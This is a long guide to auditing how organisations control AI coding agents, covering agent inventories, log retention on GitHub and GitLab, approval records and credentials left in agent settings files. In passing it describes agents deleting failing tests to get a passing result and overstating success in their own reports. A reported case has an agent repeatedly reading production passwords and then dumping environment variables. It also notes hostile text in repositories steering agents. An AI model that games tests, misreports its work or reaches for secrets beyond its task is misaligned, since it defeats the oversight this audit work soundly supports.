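# Auditing AI coding agents: what evidence to request and how to test it

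## What an audit of coding agents tests and what counts as evidence

An audit of coding agents is an independent check on whether an organisation controls the AI systems that write and change its software. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code with limited human direction. Organisations that use such agents usually claim to have several controls, such as blocking agents from passwords they do not need and requiring a person to review their code before it enters the product. An auditor has to find out whether those claims are true, and needs evidence that would look different if they were false.

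OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, developer guidance from a software security non-profit, lists Claude Code, Cursor's agent mode, Devin and Codex among the AI coding tools that run commands, install packages, use the network and push code on their own. OWASP adds that many developers run them with auto-accept on, so the agent works with all of the developer's permissions and very little oversight.

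### From instruction to merged code

A session is one continuous run of a coding agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. The software sends the model the instruction and some context, such as files from the repository (the store of a project's code and its history). The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request to open a file or run a command. The software carries out the request and sends the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

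The model can act on files only through the surrounding software, so anything that reliably stops an action must be in that software or in the systems it contacts. A line such as "never push to the main branch", in a file that the agent reads at the start, influences the model's output but can't block a push. OWASP warns that issue reports, web pages and release notes can also act as instructions once an agent reads them, so they may conflict with that line.

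Where an agent's loop runs matters to an auditor because it affects what the agent can reach. In a terminal, the text window in which developers type commands, the agent runs on the developer's own machine and by default can reach whatever the developer can. An agent inside a code editor usually has the same reach, though the developer sees its edits appear in the open files. A cloud agent copies the repository to a temporary machine that the vendor operates, works there and sends back a proposed change, using access that the organisation granted to the vendor's application. An agent can also run in the build pipeline, the automated jobs that compile, test and release software. There, an event such as a newly proposed change starts the session, and no developer need be watching. OWASP singles out pipeline agents because they process text that outsiders can write while they hold the organisation's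 secrets, so a malicious proposal can lead the agent to leak them.

In a hypothetical task, a developer tells a terminal agent that the invoice export crashes when the due date is empty, and asks for a fix and a test.

The agent starts by reading the export code. An auditor cares more about what else the session could have opened at that point than about what it did open. If the project folder also holds a file with the production database password, the session could have read the password too. At this step, the first control limits which credentials a session can reach. A credential is anything that grants access when presented, such as a password, token or key.

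Next, the agent requests to run the project's existing tests. The software shows a permission prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the action, and the developer allows it. This step is the approval control. Approval telemetry is the machine-recorded data on who or what allowed the action, and when. Under auto-accept, the software skips the prompt, and any record reflects a setting rather than a person's decision.

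The agent then tries to install a small date-handling library that was published four days ago. The request goes through a package firewall, a service between developers and public package registries that blocks packages that break a policy. The firewall blocks this one because the organisation requires packages to be at least 30 days old, so the agent uses a library already in the project. OWASP recommends a minimum age partly because models suggest package names that do not exist, and attackers watch for those names and register malicious packages under them.

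After the tests pass, the agent saves its work as a commit, which is a recorded set of changes with a message. A labelled line at the end of that message, called a commit trailer, links the commit to the session record, the stored log of instructions, model responses, tool calls and results. Traceability is the easiest control for organisations to lack without noticing, because a missing link causes no immediate failure.

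Finally the agent pushes the commit to the code-hosting platform, presenting a credential to do so, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. There a ruleset applies: a set of rules that the platform enforces on branches, tags or pushes, and that in this case demands a review by a second person. A colleague reads the change, approves it and merges it. (Rulesets can also name bypass actors, who may skip the rules.)

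When the same task runs in the vendor's cloud, it may reach the pull request without any permission prompts, which makes the ruleset the main control. In a pipeline, the session may start with secrets already loaded, in which case the limits on credentials are the most important control as well as the first.

### Design and operation

Suppose the package firewall covers only the public JavaScript registry, but the agents also install Python packages from a different registry. The firewall's design is at fault, because it may have worked every day of the year while half of the installs bypassed it. Now suppose a ruleset requires a review on every important branch, but an administrator turned it off on a Friday evening to get a release out and turned it on again on Monday. The ruleset's design is sound, but the control did not operate that weekend.

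The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *security control assessment* as determining how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". This definition covers both kinds of failure. The firewall in the example operates as intended but doesn't produce the desired outcome.

An auditor can judge a control's design from its description and its settings on any one day. To judge how the control operated, the auditor needs evidence from a trailing period, a fixed stretch of time ending at the audit date, such as the last 90 days. The amount of evidence needed depends on who or what performs the control. Software enforces a setting the same way on every request until someone changes the setting or the software, so one good test and a complete history of changes provide much of the evidence needed. People review pull requests less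 consistently, so the auditor has to examine a sample of individual reviews. If the logs for the period have expired, the auditor has little evidence of how the control operated, even if it worked perfectly.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST sorts an assessor's work into three methods. Ross and Pillitteri (2024) define them in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, which derives its procedures from NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53A Revision 5 (NIST, 2022, patched in November 2023). Examining means reviewing, inspecting or analysing something, such as a policy, a settings file or a log. Interviewing means discussing it with people. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. According to NIST's glossary entry *Test*, the results support a judgement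 about whether a control is effective over time.

Ross and Pillitteri give an example about privileged accounts that applies to coding agents with few changes. The assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether the holders use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. For agents, the questions are which agents may write to a repository, whether any others can, and whether an agent with deployment rights uses a weaker credential when it only needs to read code. The assessor can examine the access policy, the audit records and a list of privileged accounts, interview the administrators, and test the mechanism that enforces the limits. For agents, the list should come directly from the code-hosting platform, because an administrator who writes it from memory may omit some accounts.

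Each determination ends as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri allow the second result where the assessor could not obtain enough information to decide, so a missing log is a result to report. Similarly, an exception is a sampled or tested item where the control did not work or nobody can show that it did.

### Five forms of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Financial auditors have the most developed rules for judging evidence. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees audits of listed companies, applies to audits of financial statements and the controls behind them. It therefore binds few audits of coding agents, but its concepts transfer well. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, which has to rise with the risk. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. More evidence of the same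 kind cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if an auditor doubts that screenshots are reliable, forty of them are little better than one.

The PCAOB gives general factors for judging the reliability of evidence but no fixed ranking. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and originals are more reliable than converted copies. Information from the company's own systems is more reliable when the company's controls over it work. These factors suggest the following order for evidence about coding agents.

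| Form of evidence | Coding-agent example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | A page requiring human review of every agent-written change | The organisation chose a rule, and the auditor can measure practice against it | Whether any system or person applies the rule |
| Screenshot | An image of a settings page with mandatory review switched on | The setting probably had that value at one moment | The date, the repository, what lay outside the frame, and whether someone edited the image |
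| Export that the organisation made | A file of permission prompts and answers for 90 days | Detail on individual actions across a period | Whether the file is complete and unaltered |
| Export made while the auditor watches | The same file, from a query that the auditor reads before it runs | The above, with a known source, filter and time | Whether the source system recorded everything |
| Test that the auditor runs | An attempt, from an agent session, to install a forbidden package | What the control did with that attempt under those conditions | Other days, other machines and other routes |

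The table does not include interview statements because the PCAOB holds that inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. Interviews are still worth doing early because they can show the auditor where to look, such as when a developer mentions that the whole team uses auto-accept.

Before an auditor relies on an export that the organisation made, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and to decide whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. Completeness is harder to test. For example, a hypothetical file of 1,200 permission prompts could look thorough but cover only one of three teams. The auditor can find such a gap by comparing the file with a source that the file's author does not control, such as the vendor's own count of sessions.

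Often, the customer's staff download vendor logs and pass them on to the auditor. The PCAOB has a separate rule for outside information that a company provides electronically. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received and kept it, then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from an accountants' association.

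Watching the export removes much of this doubt with little effort. The auditor sees which account the administrator signs in with, reads the query and its date filter, notes the time and the number of rows, and takes a copy on the spot. The log itself may still be unreliable, because a session record on a laptop often sits in a folder that the developer, and sometimes the agent, can edit. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues for treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs that the receiving system wrote. Parnes co-founded a company that sells security products and has an interest in the subject, but the advice is consistent with PCAOB's preference for independent sources. If an agent claims in its closing message that all tests passed, the build server's log is better evidence. The auditor still needs to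 look at the change itself, since OWASP warns that agents can get a passing result by deleting failing tests.

A test by the auditor comes last in the table because it depends least on anyone's word. Unlike the exports, though, it covers only the moment when it is run. PCAOB notes that observing a process has the same limit and that people may behave differently when observed, which is also a risk with a test that staff know about in advance. If the package firewall blocks the forbidden package on 30 November, the auditor still needs the history of changes to the firewall's settings and its log of refusals for the 90 days before that. A sound conclusion about a control's operation will therefore usually rest on both a test and an export. If the two disagree, PCAOB requires further work to resolve the conflict, so the auditor can't simply choose the more convenient result.

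### Why a vendor's report does not cover the customer

An organisation asked for evidence about its coding agents may hand over the vendor's SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls at a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. Such a report can be good evidence about the vendor, but it doesn't cover the organisation's own use of the agents.

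For a cloud agent, the vendor's report may support the conclusion that the vendor keeps customers' sessions separate, which a customer's auditor could hardly test from outside. The report does not cover the customer's decision to give the vendor's application write access to every repository, or whether anyone at the customer reviews the agent's pull requests. SOC 2 reports commonly list the controls that the vendor assumes its customers will run, and this list is a useful starting point for the auditor's requests.

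Ross and Pillitteri make much the same distinction for security products in general. Testing organisations can examine a product in depth because the same product goes into hundreds of thousands of systems. Evidence of compliance, however, comes from assessing how safeguards work where an organisation has put them in place, and assessors can combine product test results with further checks on the system itself.

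Certificates made for AI agents have the same limit. Lovable (2026), which sells a coding-agent platform, announced in July that it had earned certification under AIUC-1, and said it was the first such platform to do so. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents with 51 requirements covering areas such as secrets management and secure code generation. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* points out that the certifying body also underwrites the risk, so customers of a certified agent are insured against some of its failures. That may well reassure a buyer, but an auditor still has to find out what the buyer connected the agent to and with which permissions.

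### What current guidance asks for

An OWASP cheat sheet comes closest to recommending the evidence an auditor needs. It advises developers to keep an audit trail of who approved each AI-generated change, along with the tool and model version, and to log everything pipeline agents do, with full context. It gives no procedure for checking that the trail is complete.

US agencies have concentrated on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. One is to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", and another is to validate and secure the monitors that watch agents. (US agencies now have to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".) The main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.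 Auditors should note that the definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so an organisation that uses it to decide which incidents to list will leave out every case in which hostile text in a repository steered the agent.

NIST also has a project to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and the only outline it offers, from January 2026, covers predictive AI. Until NIST publishes the agent versions, auditors who want an official procedure will have to adapt the general ones, as with the privileged accounts above.

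## Agent inventory and log retention

An auditor should begin by requesting a list of every coding agent in the organisation and copies of the records that will expire soonest. Both requests can go out weeks before fieldwork starts. Later tests draw samples from a population, which is the complete set of items, such as all commits merged in the period. If one team's agent is missing from the inventory, its sessions never enter the population, and even a perfect sample provides no evidence about that team. Expired records are a worse problem, because an auditor can still add an unlisted agent discovered in the third week but can't recreate a log that the platform has deleted.

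### What the inventory should contain

Each entry needs the product and version, where the agent runs, the identity it acts under, a named owner, the repositories it reaches and the settings that govern it. A short inventory, with invented entries, might look like this:

| Agent and version | Where it runs | Identity | Owner | Repositories | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cloud agent, updated by the vendor | Vendor's temporary machines | Its own account | Head of platform | All 85 | Central policy, exported on 3 November |
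| Terminal agent, two versions in use | 60 developer laptops | Each developer's account | None named | Whatever the developer can open | A file on each laptop |
| In-house review agent, version 2.1 | Build pipeline | An application | Payments team | 4 | A file in each repository |

The terminal agent would worry an auditor most, because no one answers for it and 60 separate files control it.

The identity column decides where an agent's actions show up. A terminal agent that pushes code with a developer's credential looks like that developer in the code host's records. Other agents act as applications. GitHub (2026) announced in October, as a public preview, that agents built with its Copilot software kit can make requests for an organisation with no signed-in user. The organisation pays for that usage directly, so an inventory compiled from developers' licences would miss these agents. One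 platform can also host agents from several vendors: on GitHub, Claude and Codex can work alongside Copilot's cloud agent, and each needs its own entry. (What each identity's credentials can open is a matter for a separate test.)

Versions matter because an update can change which controls apply. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, an article on an IT news site, Copilot's command-line tool has let some people sign in with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and no GitHub account since version 1.0.113. Administrators manage these users' model access and usage limits in Microsoft 365, so an export of the GitHub settings would not include those controls.

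The auditor should ask for the value of each setting and the dates it changed. On GitHub, an administrator can show all of an enterprise account's AI policies in the AI Controls tab, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026). The auditor should check the plugin-only setting, which GitHub added in November and leaves off by default. KBY Technologies warns that when it is off, any developer can connect Copilot to a new outside tool or data source from a personal configuration file.

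### Three checks on completeness

The auditor can check the inventory against three sets of records that its compilers do not control.

**Licence and billing records.** The finance department can list every payment to an AI vendor, including expense claims by individual developers. GitHub documents an audit log event for each Copilot licence assignment, and its AI usage reports identify applications in the `app_client_id` field. Daily usage reports are also available, but only if the enterprise has enabled the relevant policy, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot usage metrics*. Billing records miss free accounts and subscriptions that developers pay for themselves.

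An administrator of the code host can produce a list of every application with access to the organisation's repositories, with its permissions and installation date. The auditor compares this list with the agent inventory and looks for entries that appear in only one of them. An application missing from the inventory may be a forgotten agent. An inventory entry with no matching application may be a retired agent, or one that works through a developer's account, which this check can't detect.

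**Network and device records.** Proxy logs show which machines contacted the model vendors, and software inventories show which have an agent installed. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which lists agents with their owners and tools and, by Microsoft's account, can now discover local agents on employees' devices (Microsoft, 2026). An auditor can test such a tool by installing an unlisted agent on a spare laptop and checking whether it appears. These methods will probably miss personal computers that the company doesn't manage.

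Suppose, again with invented figures, that finance finds 60 licences for the terminal agent in the table, which matches the inventory. The proxy log, however, shows 74 laptops contacting the vendor. The other 14 people might have personal subscriptions, or they might only use the vendor's chat website, so the auditor checks the device records and finds the agent on nine of the 14 laptops. The auditor records an exception for the inventory and adds the nine developers' sessions to the population.

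### How long the records last

The limits below come mostly from GitHub's documentation: *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*, *REST API endpoints for rule suites*, *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*, *Audit log events for agents* and *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*. The 48-hour limit comes from GitHub's announcement of access to session data, and *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* covers the self-hosted edition. For comparison, the table includes a dashboard from GitLab, a rival code host. The dashboard is still in beta and is described in GitLab's *AI Governance*.

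| Record | How far back it goes | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub audit log: settings, access, licences, agents' actions on the site | 180 days | The page shows only the last three months unless the user enters a date range |
| GitHub Git events, such as pushes | 7 days | They share a log with the 180-day events, so a long export can look complete |
| GitHub session data through the API: prompts, responses, tool calls | 48 hours | An administrator must first enable it |
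| GitHub console's list of agent sessions | 24 hours | A short list may reflect a quiet day |
| GitHub ruleset results through the API, including bypasses | One month at most | The default is one day |
| GitHub streamed session records | From the start of streaming, for as long as the customer keeps them | GitHub trims a record's text to fit a 1 MB limit and marks it `truncated` |
| GitHub audit log on a self-hosted server | Whatever period the owner sets | The server permanently deletes anything older |
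| GitLab dashboard's counts of agents, sessions and tool calls | 7 or 30 days | Claude Code, Cursor and Codex appear only after setup |

The GitLab figures are limits on what the dashboard displays, and the underlying events may go back further. GitLab says users can download an unalterable copy of a session run on its own agent platform. An auditor should download one for any session that matters to the audit.

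Vendors may keep their own copies, but auditors should not rely on them. *GitHub Copilot*, an article on the German trade site digital-magazin.de, cites a 2024 Microsoft post saying that prompts from code editors are not stored permanently, while prompts from web features and some agent functions are kept for 28 days. Those figures are old and second-hand, so the customer's contract is a better source. For terminal agents, auditors also need to ask how long the software keeps session files on the laptop and who can change that period.

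### Session streaming

GitHub's audit log leaves out the prompts that developers send from their own machines. For Copilot, session streaming can capture these prompts, along with responses and tool calls, and send them to storage that the customer chooses. GitHub says streaming covers the cloud agent, the command-line tool, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio and partner editors such as those from JetBrains.

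Many organisations can't use session streaming, which is limited to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers whose developers have enterprise managed users (accounts the company creates and controls) or whose GitHub data stays in a chosen region. An administrator has to enable "Copilot Usage Records Streaming" and configure a destination. GitHub's documentation described session streaming as a public preview in July 2026, and its page on agent events still did so in late August. In November GitHub extended session streaming to Microsoft Agent 365. KBY Technologies, reporting that change, doesn't mention an end to the preview, so an auditor should confirm the current status with the customer's administrator.

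Organisations without streaming have to collect agent records themselves. GitHub mentions companies that use hooks (scripts that the agent's software runs at set points) to send events from Copilot's command-line tool to their own logging service. GitLab's setup command installs hooks for Claude Code and can add a background job that sends Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes. The auditor should compare the machines that send records with the machines in the inventory, because a laptop that sends no records may lack the hooks or may not have been used.

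An audit log stream can be missing events even if it is working now. If an administrator pauses the stream, GitHub holds the events for seven days. After a longer pause, the stream resumes from one week back, and after three weeks it restarts with no earlier events. Customers have six days to repair a misconfigured stream before it may lose events. Datadog, a monitoring service some customers stream to, rejects events more than 18 hours old, so a pause over one weekend can lose data. The simplest check is to count events per day for the whole period and ask about any working day with unusually few. The count should use unique event identifiers because GitHub may deliver an event twice. The auditor should also count truncated records, which probably come disproportionately from long sessions because an agent's requests tend to grow as it works.

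### An auditor who arrives on day 60

In a hypothetical audit covering 90 days, the company uses GitHub Enterprise Cloud with managed users, and its developers run Copilot's cloud agent and command-line tool. The auditor arrives on day 60 and learns that the company never turned on log streaming.

The audit log still covers all 60 days, so the auditor can see changes to settings, new licences and the cloud agent's pull requests. Git events are available only from about day 53, and ruleset results from about day 30. If an administrator bypassed a review on day 12, the rule-results API no longer returns a record of the bypass. The session data API returns data from day 58 at the earliest, and it may return nothing from before someone enabled the setting.

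Logs of cloud sessions are easier to obtain than logs of local ones. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes how to open the log of an individual session, which shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) describes how to use chat to retrieve the logs of the cloud agent's work on a pull request. The auditor can filter the audit log for the agent's actions, list the pull requests and save each session log that still exists. The auditor should save the log itself, not a chat summary of it. For the command-line tool, any text that remains may exist only in files on the developers' laptops.

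That day, the auditor should watch an administrator do the following, roughly in order of urgency:

1. Enable session streaming and the session data API, check that the destination receives a test session, and note the time.
2. Retrieve the last 48 hours through the API and copy the console's list of the last 24 hours.
3. Export the Git events.
4. Export ruleset results for every repository in scope, with the period set to a month.
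5. Save the cloud agent's session logs, oldest first.
6. Tell developers in writing to keep their local session files, and ask the IT department to postpone laptop wipes and any scheduled deletion of proxy or package firewall logs.
7. Export the audit log for the full 60 days.

The audit log comes last because it will be kept the longest. The ruleset results need further exports, for example on days 75 and 90, so that the one-month windows overlap.

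If everything works, the company will have streamed or API session data for about 32 of the 90 days. Unless the laptop files fill the gap, the auditor can only report that there was not enough information to reach a conclusion about local sessions before day 58. If the deadline allows, it may be better to audit days 60 to 150 instead. That period would have a full set of session records, but it would leave out the months in which the company kept none, and the auditor should state this omission in the report.

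### Personal data, secrets and staff monitoring

Collecting all this creates serious security and privacy risks. Developers paste customer data into prompts while debugging, and prompts can also contain source code and working credentials. KBY Technologies points out that streaming prompts into another system makes that system a store of sensitive material too. Session records also show when each developer worked and what they asked for help with, which a manager could use to rank staff. For the UK, KBY advises involving the data protection lead and including the monitoring in the staff privacy notice before it goes live.

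The usual first response to concerns about keeping logs is to restrict access. Logs can be preserved without anyone reading them, so a company can store them where only two or three named people can open them, record each time they do, and set a deletion date. A written rule should bar managers from using the logs to assess performance. Most audit tests need little of the text. Times, session identifiers, tool names and approval decisions are enough to check completeness, and the auditor can request full text only for sampled sessions.

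Redacting the sampled sessions helps protect names and secrets but weakens the sessions as evidence, because the organisation under audit decides what to hide. The auditor can reduce that problem by watching the redaction tool run on the original file and comparing a few redacted passages with the originals. Replacing each name with a fixed code is better than deleting names, since the auditor can still tell whether the person who started a session also approved its changes. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets. If the auditor finds a working credential in a record, the organisation needs to be told the same day so that it can revoke the credential.

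The auditor can also read the records on the organisation's premises and take away only notes. This suits the most sensitive sessions, but it leaves the auditor without a copy if someone later disputes a finding. The organisation can therefore keep the file, and the auditor can record its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them.

These measures seem to answer the objection for a time-limited audit with a modest sample. They are less convincing when a company permanently streams every prompt from every developer, since it has to justify that monitoring even if no auditor asks for the records.

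## Which credentials an agent can reach

An agent can leak or misuse only the credentials its sessions can read or use. For each agent in the inventory, the auditor should request a list of every credential readable from the files, settings, commands and network services available to a session. Organisations tend to list only the credentials they deliberately gave the agent, and usually omit those that developers have left on their laptops.

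Each entry needs a scope, an expiry date, an owner and the date of the last rotation (when someone last replaced the credential with a new one). From the scope and expiry date, the auditor can see how much damage a thief could do and for how long. The owner is the person who can revoke the credential in an emergency. The rotation date helps the auditor judge whether old copies still work. The list should identify each credential by a label and never include its value.

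### Where to look

| Place | How a credential gets there | What a quick search misses |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) | A start-up file sets them, and programs that the agent runs usually inherit them | Values for unrelated projects |
| Configuration files | Developers keep passwords in files such as `.env` | Files that Git ignores, which the agent can still read |
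| Tool-connection (MCP) settings | A developer pastes in a key for an outside service | Settings in the home folder, outside the project |
| Saved command approvals | The agent's software saves a command that contains a password | Approval files in other project folders |
| Session records | A prompt, an opened file or a command's output contained a credential | Separate backup copies of files that the agent edited |
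| Agent memory files | The agent wrote a credential into its notes for later sessions | Handover and deployment notes stored with the code |
| Git history | Someone committed a credential and deleted it later | Old branches |
| Cloud login caches | A cloud provider's command-line tool saves a login | Tokens that can renew an expired login |
| Build secrets | The pipeline loads them when a job starts | Secrets that every repository in the organisation shares |

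MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. MCP settings files often contain keys because setup instructions tell people to put them there. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives examples of popular setup guides that place a key or a full database login directly in the file. GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked credentials, found 24,008 distinct credentials in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

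The same credential often turns up in several places. GitGuardian also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack in which malicious JavaScript packages collected credentials from the machines that installed them. Across 6,943 machines, each working credential appeared in about eight locations on average, so deleting one copy may achieve little. The infected machines are not a random sample, but 59% were build machines, which is a good reason to search those as well as laptops.

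To compile the list, a member of staff can run a search script under the agent's account, with the same restrictions, and have it record only the names and locations of credentials. The auditor shouldn't ask the agent to print its credentials, because the agent's software would send the output to the model's vendor and save it in the session record. To find copies of the same credential without revealing it, the script can hash each value using a random key that staff delete afterwards. With an ordinary hash, anyone could recover a weak password by hashing likely guesses.

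A script may still have more or less access than the agent. To check, the auditor can put a harmless text file beside a credential file and ask the agent to read the text file with each of its tools. Each tool needs its own test because restrictions may cover only some of them. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub integration could hide build secrets from shell commands while its file-reading tool could still read them. Anthropic has since fixed this.

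### How a saved approval stores a password

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a permission prompt before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Some rules cover a pattern, such as any command that starts with `npm test`, while others contain the exact command. If the developer approves `PGPASSWORD=harbour7 psql -h db.example.com`, which opens a database, in this way, the password `harbour7` stays in the file as plain text. A later session can read it there even if the developer has removed it from every other file.

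Claude Code tries to keep this file out of Git by adding it to a list of ignored files on the developer's machine. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that the list isn't stored in the repository, so a colleague's copy may not be protected. The list also has no effect if Git was already tracking the file.

Apiiro, which sells application security software, searched public GitHub for these files from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one credential, for a total of 1,379 distinct credentials. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that these included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

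Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten approval files over 8 KB held a credential, against fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. An auditor with limited time should therefore open the largest files first. The auditor should also check agents other than Claude Code. Of the 16 agents that Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved full commands by default, but Apiiro also found credentials in the automatic approval settings of GitHub's Copilot, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.

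Apiiro identified credentials by their format and context and did not try to use them, so its study can't show how many were live. One organisation it warned confirmed that its key had worked. Infobae reported that GitGuardian, in a separate count published on 9 November, found 31,088 distinct credentials in copies of the file uploaded since January 2025, and that 5,343 of them (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. This count is much larger than Apiiro's partly because it includes files that have since been deleted. Monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April to 959 in October, for reasons GitGuardian doesn't know, so an auditor may find more in old commits than in recent ones.

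Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore any that it creates. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 appearances of credentials and found every one in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, which is fairly strong evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules. It is less clear who published them. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was listed as a co-author of a commit that changed the file, but that doesn't show whether the person or the agent chose to include the file.

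For the credential list, whether anyone has searched these files matters more than the cause. UpGuard, a security company that analysed the permissions in 18,470 of them, described them as containing no credentials. An organisation could easily have made the same assumption and left the files out of its search.

### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

Many organisations will answer the auditor's request with a report from a credential scanner that found nothing. Scanners mostly look for known formats, such as the `glpat-` at the start of a GitLab token, or for long random strings. A password like `harbour7` in a database command has neither feature. Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, calls such a password "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line", and a scanner can miss it.

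Apiiro ran two common scanners on the 1,122 files in which it had found credentials. Gitleaks flagged 564 and missed half, TruffleHog flagged 643 and missed 43%, and using both would still have missed 215 files (19%). These rates depend on Apiiro's own method of finding credentials. The true miss rates would be higher if Apiiro overlooked the same kinds of password as the scanners, and lower if some of its finds were not credentials. Apiiro also has a commercial interest in showing that free scanners fall short.

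Hush Security, which also has products to sell, reached a similar result with different files. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes Hush's study of about 82,000 public configuration files. For each setting that expects a credential, the researchers recorded whether it held a real value, a reference to a value stored elsewhere, a placeholder or nothing. About 12% held what appeared to be a real credential. Of those credentials, 55% had no format that identifies a vendor, including 31% that were tokens for organisations' internal MCP servers. A scanner that relies on vendor formats will therefore be worst at finding credentials for an organisation's own systems, where a leak may matter most.

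Hush's figures also show why the list needs scope and expiry. Of the credentials whose scope the researchers could classify, 53% gave access to an entire organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a known expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. Hush never tried to log in with any of them, so some may have stopped working years ago. GitHub's search limits its results and leaves out copied repositories, so Hush treats its figures as lower bounds.

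A scan can also find no credentials because it covered only current files. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 files that held credentials, and in 243 cases it found another credential that someone had deleted from the current version. GitLab says in the Japanese edition of its guide that its scheduled scan reads a project's whole history on the first run but needs an extra setting to do so every week. GitLab's check on incoming code rejects only known token formats. The auditor should therefore ask for the scanner's settings along with its report, and check which folders, branches and periods it covered.

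The auditor can test the scanner in a few minutes by adding two invented credentials to a copy of an approval file and scanning it. One credential should be in a known vendor's format, and the other should be an ordinary password in a database command. If the scanner flags only the vendor-format credential, a clean report is weak evidence that the files contain no passwords. The auditor can then search the approval files for the text that comes before passwords in commands, such as `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` and `mysql -p`, and read the largest files in full.

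### Whether agents leak more than people do

GitGuardian compared public commits from 2025 that named Claude Code as a co-author with the rest of public GitHub. Over the year, 3.2% of Claude Code's commits contained a credential, against 1.5% of all public commits. Press reports repeated the finding that the agent doubles the leak rate, but it was out of date by the end of that year. GitGuardian's monthly figures peak at 31 credentials per 1,000 Claude Code commits in August and fall to 13 in December, about the same as for commits by people alone. (The yearly figure is also slightly higher than the peak month, which is impossible for an average, so GitGuardian must have counted the two differently.)

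Even the August gap doesn't show that the agent caused the leaks. From April, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as others, so there were more lines where a credential could appear, and the difference had disappeared by the end of the year. People who adopted the agent early may also have been less careful or less experienced than other developers. A co-author line shows that the agent took part in a commit, but not who supplied the password. If a developer deleted the line, GitGuardian couldn't count the commit as the agent's.

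All of these studies covered public code, and company repositories may well contain credentials more often. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers may take less care with code they expect to stay private. Organisations that pay for monitoring are not typical, so an auditor shouldn't use either percentage to estimate how many of a particular company's repositories contain credentials.

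A credential can also leave the company without appearing in any commit. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that NordLayer, a security company, found with its own monitoring product. A quality engineer asked a coding agent to review proposed changes. The project's instructions told the agent to get a GitLab token from a configuration file, which also held production passwords and a token for the human resources system. The agent read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the agent printed all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords.

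This is a single case that a company chose to publish to promote a product, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. TechRadar doesn't mention any later misuse of the passwords. The case does show that an agent can send credentials to a vendor every few days even when a scan of the repository finds nothing. An auditor can check for this by searching session records for reads of known credential files and counting the sessions that contain one.

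In another incident described by NordLayer, an employee's agent could not open internal documents through its MCP connection. The employee asked whether a new access token would work instead, and it did. A new token like this can make any credential list out of date within a day, so the auditor should repeat the search near the end of the audit.

### Designs that keep credentials away from agents

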